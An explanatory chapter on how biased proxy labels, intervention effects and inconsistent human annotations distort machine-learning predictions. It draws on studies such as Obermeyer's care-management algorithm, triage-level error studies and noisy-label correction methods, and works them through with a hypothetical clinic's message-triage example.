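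### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested the effect of the label directly. They trained three new models on the same kind of data in the same way, changing only the label each one predicted. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest in data not used for training.

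| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group was nearly twice as large under the chronic-conditions model as under the cost model. A developer comparing only the first three columns might think the choice of label hardly mattered, because each model did best on its own label but reasonably well on the others.

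The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

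Doctors made the final decision for many patients, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, regardless of the commercial score, would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

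Cost was an understandable label. These programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Using a count of chronic conditions as the label could still understate need among people with poor access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, returned to this case using synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the actual number. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions,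 who made up about a third of the data, and too high for four healthier groups.

The underpredicted group held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records. That difference accounts for part of the racial gap, but a racial gap also remained within the group. Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simple models that differed only in their label. The model trained on costs overpredicted women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, and the model trained on health had no such gap. An audit that checked only race would have missed this gap between women and men. Modenesi and colleagues warn that an audit against the recorded outcome can't detect a bias in that outcome. Their own audit worked because the data also included a measure of health.

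### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Giving a model every available feature can be the wrong choice when the label is a proxy for the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Developers often do this because they expect useful features to help and training to ignore the rest, which is sound reasoning when the label is the true outcome.

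Let $T$ be the true outcome and $Y$ the recorded label. The model already uses the features $X$, and the developers are considering another feature, $Z$. With plentiful data and a flexible enough model, training produces one of two functions:

$$f_X = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \qquad \text{or} \qquad f_{XZ} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z]$$

Adding $Z$ can't make the best prediction of $Y$ worse. To see what it does to the prediction of $T$, we can rearrange the terms in the paper's proof to get the change in mean squared error:

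$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{XZ}-T)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f_X-T)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_{XZ}\mid X)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f_{XZ},T\mid X)\big]$$

The variance measures how much the new feature changes the predictions for cases that otherwise look the same. The covariance measures whether those changes follow the true outcome. If the covariance is zero or negative, the right-hand side can't be negative, so, as the paper's theorem states, adding the feature can't help and does harm whenever it changes the predictions.

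A corollary gives a simpler test for a model that is linear in $Z$. If, among cases with the same $X$, the feature is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome $T$, or the other way round, the developers should leave it out. They can calculate the correlation with the label from their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about the correlation with $T$ because the data don't contain $T$.

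Opposite signs are enough to make a feature harmful. By the equation, a feature is also harmful if its covariance term is positive but less than half of the variance term.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers train such software on arrests because they can't observe crimes directly. Suppose two people each have two earlier arrests. One lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other where a tenth do. The first person has probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. But the first is more likely to be arrested for any future offence, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input may give the higher risk score to the person who offends less.

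The paper builds a small mathematical model of this, in which arrests depend on both behaviour and policing, and behaviour persists over time. With the paper's settings and no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, the model gives these mean squared errors.

| Features used | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

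Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1 in both columns. The model with the extra feature is therefore the best of the three at predicting arrests and the worst at predicting behaviour. The result changes if neighbourhood affects behaviour strongly enough, because the feature then carries information about the true outcome.

The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The later arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the later offences. If they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and with the same number of arrests, leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions of offending. If they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more, including the neighbourhood was better. The data alone can't show which assumption is right.

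In the medical example, researchers could check the models' selections against a measure of need. Using the same synthetic records as Modenesi and colleagues, Zanger-Tishler's team trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, including past costs, race, sex and age. The other dropped the costs and demographic details and kept 128 predictors of current health. To measure need, they counted how many selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

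The synthetic data imitate the statistical patterns of the original records, so this isn't a test on real patients. The smaller model also dropped 22 predictors at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. Still, both models were trained on the same poor label, and the one with less information did better on a measure closer to the programme's purpose.

Adding $Z$ can reduce the error but never increase it if the label is the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the features. In that case, $f_{XZ}$ differs from $\mathbb{E}[T \mid X,Z]$ only by a constant, so the covariance in the equation equals the variance, and the change in error is minus the variance. A scale whose readings vary randomly around the true weight would produce such a label for a patient's weight. Medical costs are not such a label for medical need, because the difference between cost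 and need depends on who the patient is.

The clinic could face the same problem with a feature that records whether a message greets the clinician by name. Suppose half of the heartburn messages contain such a greeting, and 30% of each group are urgent. Staff mark 15% of the messages with a greeting as urgent and 5% of the others, so the average is still 10%. Without the feature, the model predicts 0.10 for every heartburn message. Adding it changes the predictions to 0.15 for messages with a greeting and 0.05 for the others, which matches the staff's marks better. But the average squared distance from the correct value of 0.30 rises from 0.0400 to 0.0425, and patients who don't write a greeting fall further down the queue.

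### Outcomes that treatment has changed

An accurate label can still be misleading if someone has already acted on the risk that the model is supposed to predict. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in a 2015 paper on predicting deaths from pneumonia. In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, and a model learned this pattern. They died less often because doctors knew they were at high risk and gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

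Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. Let $t(x)$ be the share of patients with features $x$ who got prompt treatment in the past, and let $r_1(x)$ and $r_0(x)$ be the risks of harm with and without it. The archive gives the mixture

$$p(x) = t(x)\,r_1(x) + \big(1-t(x)\big)\,r_0(x)$$

When the clinic decides whom to treat first, it needs to know each patient's risk of harm if they wait, $r_0(x)$. Suppose it trained a model with "came to harm within a week" as the label. Staff treated 90% of patients with crushing chest pain at once, and 2% of these came to harm, compared with 20% of those who had to wait. The recorded risk for chest pain is therefore $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.20$, or 3.8%. Patients with a fever and a persistent cough always waited, and 6% came to harm. The model would correctly predict 3.8% and 6%, and so rank the patients with a cough ahead of those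 with chest pain, even though waiting is more dangerous for the patients with chest pain.

The clinic could try to estimate $r_0(x)$ from the patients who waited. This works only if nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. If staff phoned the patients with chest pain and let only the mildest cases wait, the 20% understates the danger for the others. Guerdan and colleagues call this confounding, and standard causal methods can't fully correct for it. If staff had responded to every patient with chest pain, the archive would contain no such patients who waited, and so no information about $r_0(x)$ for this group.

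Staff marks avoid this problem because staff make them before any treatment. Guerdan and colleagues class labels assigned by human annotators as outcomes that the decision can't influence. The clinic therefore has to weigh a label that hurried staff often get wrong against one that is accurate but reflects the staff's own response. Obermeyer's team had a similar concern that the care programme might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled, so they ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

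### Diagnoses that depend on who seeks care

Medical records contain a diagnosis only if a patient sought help and a clinician looked for the illness, recognised it and wrote it down. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that in health data both the features and the outcomes are measured imperfectly. Models trained on such data can therefore reproduce or even magnify existing medical mistakes.

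Suppose 20 people have a stroke in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 90% of the stroke patients go to hospital and doctors scan 90% of those, so the records contain about 16 strokes. In the second group, 70% go to hospital and doctors scan 60% of those, so the records contain about 8. A model trained on these diagnoses would predict about half the stroke risk for the second group.

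Research on real stroke diagnoses has found a gap in the same direction. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024), a working paper on Florida, estimates that doctors miss strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they test Black patients less. This estimate is possible because a missed stroke can often be inferred from the patient's later records. Those records can therefore provide a better label than the original diagnosis, at least for patients who come back.

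Features can have the same fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury to predict strokes. All three identify people who use a lot of health care and are therefore more likely to get a diagnosis, but they have little to do with strokes themselves. By the theorem above, such features are candidates for removal unless heavy users of care actually have more strokes.

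One possible remedy is to train only on people who had reasonable access to care. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, using a survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over. They trained one model on everyone and another without the 4,421 people who had reported an unmet need for care. When applied to the full group, the second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits and 9.6% more hospital admissions than the first. Predicted admissions were 28.2% higher for people from poorer households and 1.2% higher for people from richer ones.

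The direction of the change fits the idea that poor access had lowered the recorded figures. However, the two training groups also differed in other ways, which Lee and colleagues say may explain some of the difference. When they removed the answer about unmet need from the predictors, the increases shrank to 6.3% and 6.9%. The label was also still the amount of care people used. Even among those who reported no unmet need, members of the Scheduled Castes, which India's government recognises as historically disadvantaged, averaged 1.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 3.0 for people outside the listed caste groups.

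### Bias that reverses and bias that carries over

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showed that a model trained on biased decisions can either inherit the bias or reverse it, so that it favours the group that people had treated unfairly. Which of these happens depends on the label and on how people's decisions shaped the data.

The clinic can illustrate both results. Suppose two groups of patients each send 1,000 messages, of which the usual 2%, or 20, are urgent. Staff phone some patients back and learn from the call whether the message was urgent. They take group B's complaints less seriously and phone those patients only when the message sounds alarming. They phone 40 patients from group A, 16 of whom had sent urgent messages, and 10 from group B, 8 of whom had.

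| Training label | Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff phoned the patient | 4% | 1% | The bias carries over |
| Staff found the message urgent, with everyone else counted as routine | 1.6% | 0.8% | The bias carries over |
| Staff found the message urgent, using only patients they phoned | 40% | 80% | The bias reverses |

All three labels come from the same phone calls. A model trained on the third would rank an otherwise identical message from group B higher, because staff had phoned only the most alarming cases in that group. This now favours group B, but it is still an error because the two groups have the same share of urgent messages. Rambachan and Roth's result therefore means that developers can't predict the direction of the error from the prejudice alone, not that biased data is safe to use. To predict the direction, developers must also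 work out which decisions created the label and which cases are missing.

### Finding a bad label and replacing it

When the true outcome is missing, an auditor can compare the label with a second measure. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on several others, as Obermeyer's team did with costs and chronic conditions. The auditor has to choose the second measure carefully, because the comparison won't reveal a flaw that both measures share.

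*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of clinical need. The measure must not be a function of the training label or of the features that went into that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of care, and it must come from outside the data fed to the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the fairness audit is informative only under the framework, and developers should look for a better measure before reaching a verdict. For the clinic, a second staff member's hurried mark would not meet the conditions, but a later review of the patient's hospital records might.

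Another approach looks for suspicious labels without a second measure. It trains a model on the labels and checks where the model's predictions disagree with them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on medical and other images in which the labels are outlines of objects. The researchers deliberately damaged the outlines for one subgroup. The audit identified which subgroup had the errors and in which direction they went, but it became weaker when all of the subgroup's outlines were damaged. A model trained only on bad labels for a group learns to reproduce them, so the disagreement disappears. In the clinic, this method might reveal that staff correctly mark some heartburn messages as urgent and miss similar ones, but it would find nothing if staff marked all of them as routine.

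Collecting the true outcome for a small sample is more dependable. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest doing this when a full set of true labels would cost too much, since even a sample too small for training can help developers choose features. If the clinic traced what happened to 300 randomly chosen patients who wrote about heartburn, it would expect to find about 90 urgent cases, of which staff had marked 30 as urgent. Its estimate of the share of urgent messages would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to show that 0.10 is far too low.

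Multiplying all the clinic's predictions for heartburn messages by three would give the right average, but not necessarily the right prediction for each message. If staff respond to greetings as in the earlier example, 0.15 and 0.05 would become 0.45 and 0.15, when both should be 0.30. To get the individual predictions right, the clinic would have to know how the staff's errors vary from message to message, or train on a better label.

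Training on a better label can also reveal something that experts overlooked. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues studied X-rays of knees with arthritis. Radiologists' standard severity grades left much of the difference in pain between Black and White patients unexplained. The researchers trained a model to predict the pain patients reported, and its scores explained more of the difference than the grades did. This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades missed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the study, along with Obermeyer's, as evidence that training on the true outcome can make predictions fairer and more accurate.

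Reported pain suits that purpose because the treatment is meant to relieve pain, but it would be a poor label for finding tumours. Sometimes people disagree about the purpose. A care programme can aim to help the sickest patients, to help those who would improve most, or to prevent expensive emergencies, and each aim needs a different label. The manufacturer's revised index combined health with cost, so someone had to decide how much each should count.

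## How disagreement among labellers enters the model

Even after the clinic has decided what its label should record, two staff members can mark the same message differently. An archive usually keeps one mark per message, so the data doesn't show the disagreement, but it still changes what a model learns. How much harm it does depends on why people disagree.

### Why two people mark the same message differently

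*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists four main sources of inconsistent labels: too little information, too little expertise, human error and subjective judgement. For the clinic, it also helps to split subjective judgement into differing standards and real ambiguity in the message, because a written rule can settle only the difference in standards.

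A slip is a label that the labeller would correct on a second look. For example, a tired nurse might overlook the last line of a long message or click the wrong button.

Labellers can also disagree because they have different information. One nurse has the patient's chart open, sees that he takes a blood thinner and marks his nosebleed urgent. Another sees only his message and marks it routine. Guerdan and colleagues point out that people often use context that isn't among a model's inputs, such as a phone call or a live test result. If a model only ever receives the message, it can't distinguish the first nurse's correct label from a random error.

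Careful people with the same information still disagree when their standards differ. One nurse marks every fever in a young baby urgent, and another does so only if the baby is also drowsy. Neither would change their mind on a second reading. A labeller with too little training may apply a wrong rule just as consistently.

Finally, some messages are ambiguous. If a patient writes that she has "felt a bit off" since starting new tablets, experienced nurses with the full chart and an agreed rule could still reasonably disagree about the label.

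The clinic can partly separate these causes by showing staff some messages twice. A nurse who marks a message differently the second time either made a mistake or found the message ambiguous. If nurses repeat their own marks but differ from each other, they probably have different standards. If agreement rises when everyone can see the chart, missing information caused some of the disagreement.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

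$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two nurses each marked a random 2% of messages urgent, they would agree on 96% of messages and have a kappa of zero. If they agreed on 98%, kappa would be about 0.49. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two people. Sylolypavan and colleagues collect earlier findings, including a kappa of 0.34 for pathologists judging breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports.

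### The noise formula

Let $p$ be the probability that a message with given features is in fact urgent, and let $\eta$, as before, be the probability that staff mark it urgent. Let $a$ be the share of urgent messages that staff mark routine, and $b$ the share of routine messages that they mark urgent. A message gets an urgent mark if it is urgent and staff recognise it, or if it is routine and they get it wrong:

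$$\eta = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = (1-a-b)\,p + b$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for error rates that can differ from message to message. Because minimising log loss leads to $\eta$, the formula gives the probability that a flexible model learns to predict when it has plenty of data. For the heartburn messages, $p$ is 0.30, $a$ is two thirds and $b$ is zero, which again gives 0.10.

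Some noise does surprisingly little harm. Suppose staff make both kinds of error at the same rate $f$, which is below one half. Then

$$\eta - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The multiplier is positive, so $\eta$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. If labellers get 20% of urgent messages and 20% of non-urgent messages wrong, a message that is 70% likely to be urgent has $\eta = 0.62$, and one that is 30% likely has $\eta = 0.38$. A classifier that flags messages above 50% therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if $f$ varies between messages, as long as each message's two error rates are equal and below one half.

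*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains the same robustness in terms of whole models. Uniformly random label errors preserve the expected order of the candidate models, so empirical risk minimisation can still find a good one. If a fraction $f$ of the labels are flipped, a model with true error rate $e$ has an expected error rate of $f + (1-2f)e$ against the noisy labels. With 10% noise, the error rates of models A and B rise from 2% and 6.4% to 11.6% and 15.1%. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, so the clinic needs more messages to detect it. At 40% noise the gap would be a fifth of its original size, and the clinic would need roughly 25 times as many messages as with clean labels.

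The guarantee has two limits. First, it assumes a flexible model. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio have shown that a linear model trained with a convex loss can do little better than random guessing, even when the noise is symmetric. Second, the guarantee holds only at the 50% cut-off. At any other threshold, the right decision depends on the noise rate. This matters to a clinic that flags messages at low probabilities, and it is part of the reason that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues study noise and unequal costs together in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018).

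Lopsided noise is more harmful. If staff mark 40% of urgent messages routine and never make the opposite error, the formula becomes $\eta = 0.6p$. A message that is 70% likely to be urgent then scores 0.42, and a classifier with a 50% cut-off labels it routine. The classifier flags only messages that are more than 83% likely to be urgent.

Multiplying every probability by 0.6 leaves the order of the messages unchanged. Error rates that vary with the content of a message can change the order too. Suppose messages about a swollen leg are urgent 15% of the time, and staff recognise all the urgent ones. The model scores these messages 0.15 and ranks them above the heartburn messages, which it scores 0.10 even though they are twice as likely to be urgent.

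*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts label noise by what the error rate depends on, and its categories fit the clinic.

| Type of noise | The error rate depends on | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | A nurse clicks the wrong button |
| Class-level | The true outcome | Staff miss 40% of urgent messages of every kind |
| Group-level | The true outcome and the patient's group | Staff miss more urgent messages from one group |
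| Instance-level | The true outcome and the message itself | Staff miss two thirds of urgent heartburn messages |

Slips are often close to uniform. Differing standards and missing information usually aren't, since they affect some kinds of message more than others.

People also tend to make more errors on hard cases. Menon and colleagues prove that such errors leave the order of cases unchanged if they are most common where the true probability is near one half and if the difference between the two error rates meets a further condition. They tested a version of this on images of handwritten sixes and sevens. They removed the images closest to the boundary between the two digits, then flipped training labels more often for the remaining images that were easiest to confuse. With 30% of the labels wrong, a simple linear model classified 94% of new images correctly. With 45% wrong, its accuracy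 fell to 69%, compared with 81% for a method designed for this kind of error.

### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

In most archives, one person labels each case, so researchers can't see what would have happened with a different labeller. Sylolypavan and colleagues could make that comparison because eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 snapshots of patients on a five-point scale, from A for relatively stable to E for severely unstable. Each snapshot consisted of the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen the patient received, and the patient's blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate.

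The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 snapshots from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The researchers treated A as the correct answer for the first half and E for the second.

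The models often disagreed, with kappa between pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48 (mean 0.255). They disagreed more about patients who were about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about patients who were about to die (0.267), but this difference is uncertain because the consultants had given few E labels for the models to learn from.

Slips can't explain all of the disagreement between two of the consultants. The models reproduced both consultants' labels well, which suggests that each consultant followed a fairly consistent rule. But one gave the middle label, C, to 2 of the 60 patients and E to 6, while the other gave C to 22 and E to 1. On the Bern data, the models trained on their labels had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other. A hospital would get a noticeably different model depending on which of the two it hired to label its data.

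The researchers also tested majority vote, the usual way to turn several opinions into one label. They trained one model on the vote of all 11 consultants and another on the vote of only those whose own models had scored above 0.7 at reproducing their labels. The first classified about 25% of the Bern snapshots correctly and the second about 44% (micro-averaged F1 scores of 0.254 and 0.438, which equal accuracy when each case gets exactly one class). Both figures are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but the models could also answer B, C or D, which always counted as wrong. People may avoid the ends of a scale, and voting could make extreme labels even rarer.

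This is good evidence that the choice of labeller matters and weaker evidence for the selective vote. With only 60 cases, a score near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the cut-off can't reliably separate consistent consultants from inconsistent ones. A consultant who applied a simple but wrong rule would also pass. When the researchers used five hours of data for each patient and looser cut-offs for "leaving" and "dying", the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one, and agreement about deaths rose to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.579.

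The low agreement in Bern can't all come from the consultants either, because models trained on so few cases are unstable and these had to classify patients from another country. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models performed poorly and call for a larger study with more balanced labels. They had no record of what eventually happened to the 60 Glasgow patients, so they couldn't check which consultants had judged them correctly.

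### Triage levels from 5.3 million emergency visits

A much larger study measured errors in labels that hospitals record every day. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse assigns a triage level that determines how soon a doctor sees them. More than 70% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from I (most urgent) to V. These levels would be convenient labels for training triage software because nearly every visit has one.

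*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked the triage levels given in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses first agreed on how to recognise a wrong level from the care that followed. For example, they counted a level III patient as under-triaged if the patient then needed a life-saving intervention or certain critical drugs, and a level II or III patient as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests or scans. A program applied these rules to every record, and in a blind check of 200 records its results matched the clinicians' judgements 96% of the time.

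By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The 3.3% looks small because most patients aren't critically ill. Of the patients who needed critical interventions, nurses put only 65.9% in level I or II. They correctly kept 83.4% of the other patients out of those levels.

These figures fit into the noise formula, with $a = 0.341$ and $b = 0.166$. If the error rates were the same for all patients, a model trained to predict whether a nurse would assign level I or II would learn

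$$\eta = 0.493\,p + 0.166$$

A patient who was certain to need critical care would get a score of 0.66, and one who was certain not to need it would get 0.17. With a 50% cut-off, the model would treat a patient as urgent only if their true probability of needing critical care was above 68%.

But the error rates differ between groups of patients. After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. For people taking insulin or a common type of diabetes drug, the risk was 30.3% higher than for people who took neither. Rates of under-triage also varied threefold between hospitals.

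A model trained on these levels would reproduce the errors that its inputs can predict. If nurses misread forms at random, their errors largely average out, and the model may be more consistent than any individual nurse. But if nurses tend to underrate diabetic patients with low blood sugar, and the inputs include medication, the model will learn to underrate them too. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't reliably prevent the model from learning the racial difference, because other inputs can carry the same information.

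The standard in this study has weaknesses. The program used data on the care each patient later received, which the nurse couldn't know, so some of the "errors" reflected missing information or a patient getting worse after triage. That care also depended on doctors, and Sax and colleagues suggest that over-triage may influence how many tests doctors order. If so, assigning too urgent a level could lead to tests that make it look correct. The researchers didn't study patients' outcomes or version 5 of the index, which came out in 2023.

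A different standard can give very different rates. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* assessed the same index against the hospital unit that admitted each of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and found 65.5% over-triage and 1.3% under-triage. The patients also differed from those in California, so the standard explains only part of the difference in rates.

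### Combining several labels into one

The clinic could ask three people to read each archived message, but it would still need a rule for combining their marks. Suppose each reader independently marks an urgent message urgent with probability 0.4, and a routine message urgent with probability 0.02. Majority vote then marks an urgent message urgent 35% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

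If one urgent mark is enough, the figure is 78%:

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

The table applies these rules to the clinic's 10,000 messages.

| Rule | Urgent messages marked urgent (of 200) | Routine messages marked urgent (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80 | 196 |
| Majority of three readers | 70 | 12 |
| Any of three readers | 157 | 576 |
| All three readers | 13 | 0 |

Majority vote removes nearly all the false urgent marks, but it misses more urgent messages than a single reader does. Adding readers would make it miss even more, because each reader is more likely to miss an urgent message than to notice it. With 11 readers, a majority would mark an urgent message urgent only about 25% of the time.

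The choice of rule affects the model by changing $a$ and $b$. With the same readers holding the same opinions, a model trained on majority votes would learn a probability of 0.25 for a message that is 70% likely to be urgent, while a model trained on the "any reader" rule would learn 0.57.

Choosing between these rules requires a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which statistics alone can't settle. Moving from majority vote to "any reader" adds about 86 correct urgent marks and about 565 false ones, or between six and seven false marks for each correct one. A clinic that considers one missed case as bad as 20 false alarms would therefore prefer "any reader". A clinic that uses majority vote by default is in effect giving missed cases less weight, possibly without anyone noticing.

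The figures in the table also depend on the readers making independent errors. If all three believe that heartburn is harmless, they will mark the same messages routine and no voting rule will help. A probability of 0.4 could mean either that everyone is unsure about the message or that two fifths of the staff would always mark it urgent. If those two fifths were the nurses with cardiology experience, a majority vote would usually overrule the readers who knew most.

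### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If the clinic knows how often its staff make each kind of error, it can build this into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), give a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true outcomes. Let $L_1$ be the ordinary loss if the message is urgent and $L_0$ the loss if it is routine. The corrected losses are:

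$$\text{marked urgent:}\quad \frac{(1-b)L_1 - aL_0}{1-a-b} \qquad\qquad \text{marked routine:}\quad \frac{(1-a)L_0 - bL_1}{1-a-b}$$

Take the case where $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is zero, and suppose the model gives a message a probability of 0.7. The ordinary log losses are 0.357 if the message is urgent and 1.204 if it isn't. The corrected loss is −0.208 when staff marked the message urgent and 1.204 when they marked it routine. Staff mark a truly urgent message correctly 60% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is

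$$0.6 \times (-0.208) + 0.4 \times 1.204 = 0.357$$

This is the loss the model would have had with a perfect label. The negative value compensates for the urgent messages that staff marked routine.

Natarajan and colleagues also prove that reweighting the two kinds of error can produce the same decisions. For a model that outputs probabilities, this amounts to moving the cut-off. In the example, the clinic would flag messages scoring above 0.30 instead of 0.50, including the one that scored 0.42. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

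The researchers had corrupted those labels themselves, so the errors followed the assumed pattern. A clinic has to estimate its error rates, and a wrong estimate distorts the correction. If staff miss 20% of urgent messages but the clinic assumes they miss 40%, a message that is 70% likely to be urgent gets a corrected probability of 0.93. The clinic can't detect this mistake from the labels alone, because a recorded rate of 0.42 fits two cases equally well: perfect labels for messages that are 42% likely to be urgent, and labels that miss 40% of urgent messages when each message is 70% likely to be urgent.

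If some messages are certainly urgent and staff make errors on them at the usual rate, the share of these that staff mark routine is an estimate of $a$. Tracing the outcomes of a random sample of messages is safer because staff probably make fewer errors on obvious emergencies. Diochnos notes that learning algorithms often need at least an upper limit on the amount of noise, which researchers can sometimes estimate from the data if the noise is uniform.

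Later methods extend the correction but still depend on accurate error rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) handles any number of classes by using a table of the probabilities that each true class receives each label. For five triage levels, that table contains 20 error rates. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a correction for a different family of training objectives and also assumes that the error rates have been estimated correctly. The most relevant tests therefore use errors that clinicians made. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compares ten methods on seven sets of medical images, using both labels from clinical practice and artificial errors, and measures how accurately the methods estimate the error rates.

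Even a perfect correction works only on average. If staff miss 40% of the 200 urgent messages, 80 of them sit among 9,880 messages marked routine, and staff can't tell from the error rate which ones they are. Nagaraj and colleagues call this a "lottery of mistakes" and prove that adjusting the loss cannot avoid it. They propose generating many plausible versions of the true labels, training a model on each, and looking for cases where the models often disagree with those labels. The clinic could send such messages to a person. The method can show staff which predictions to trust least, but it still requires a correct description of the noise.

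### Finding wrong labels

The clinic can again look for marks that disagree with a model's predictions, this time to find individual wrong labels. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published a widely used method of this kind, called confident learning, in 2021. It first gets a prediction for every message from a model that didn't train on that message. Then it calculates the average predicted probability of "urgent" among the messages that staff marked urgent. If that average is 0.35 and a message marked routine has a predicted probability of 0.60, the method treats the routine label as a probable error. The same comparison for the other label finds messages that staff wrongly marked urgent, and the counts give estimates of $a$ and $b$. The clinic can then remove the messages with suspect labels or have someone reread them.

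Like the audit of image outlines, this method misses errors that the model has learned to reproduce. It would probably find a stroke message that a nurse marked routine by accident, since staff marked most similar messages urgent. It wouldn't find the heartburn errors, because the model gives those messages 0.10, far below 0.35.

Northcutt and other colleagues also applied the method in 2021 to the test sets of ten popular machine-learning benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the errors it suggested. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known photo collection. On the mislabelled images, smaller models were often better than larger ones at predicting the corrected label, so a test set with enough errors can give a worse model the highest score.

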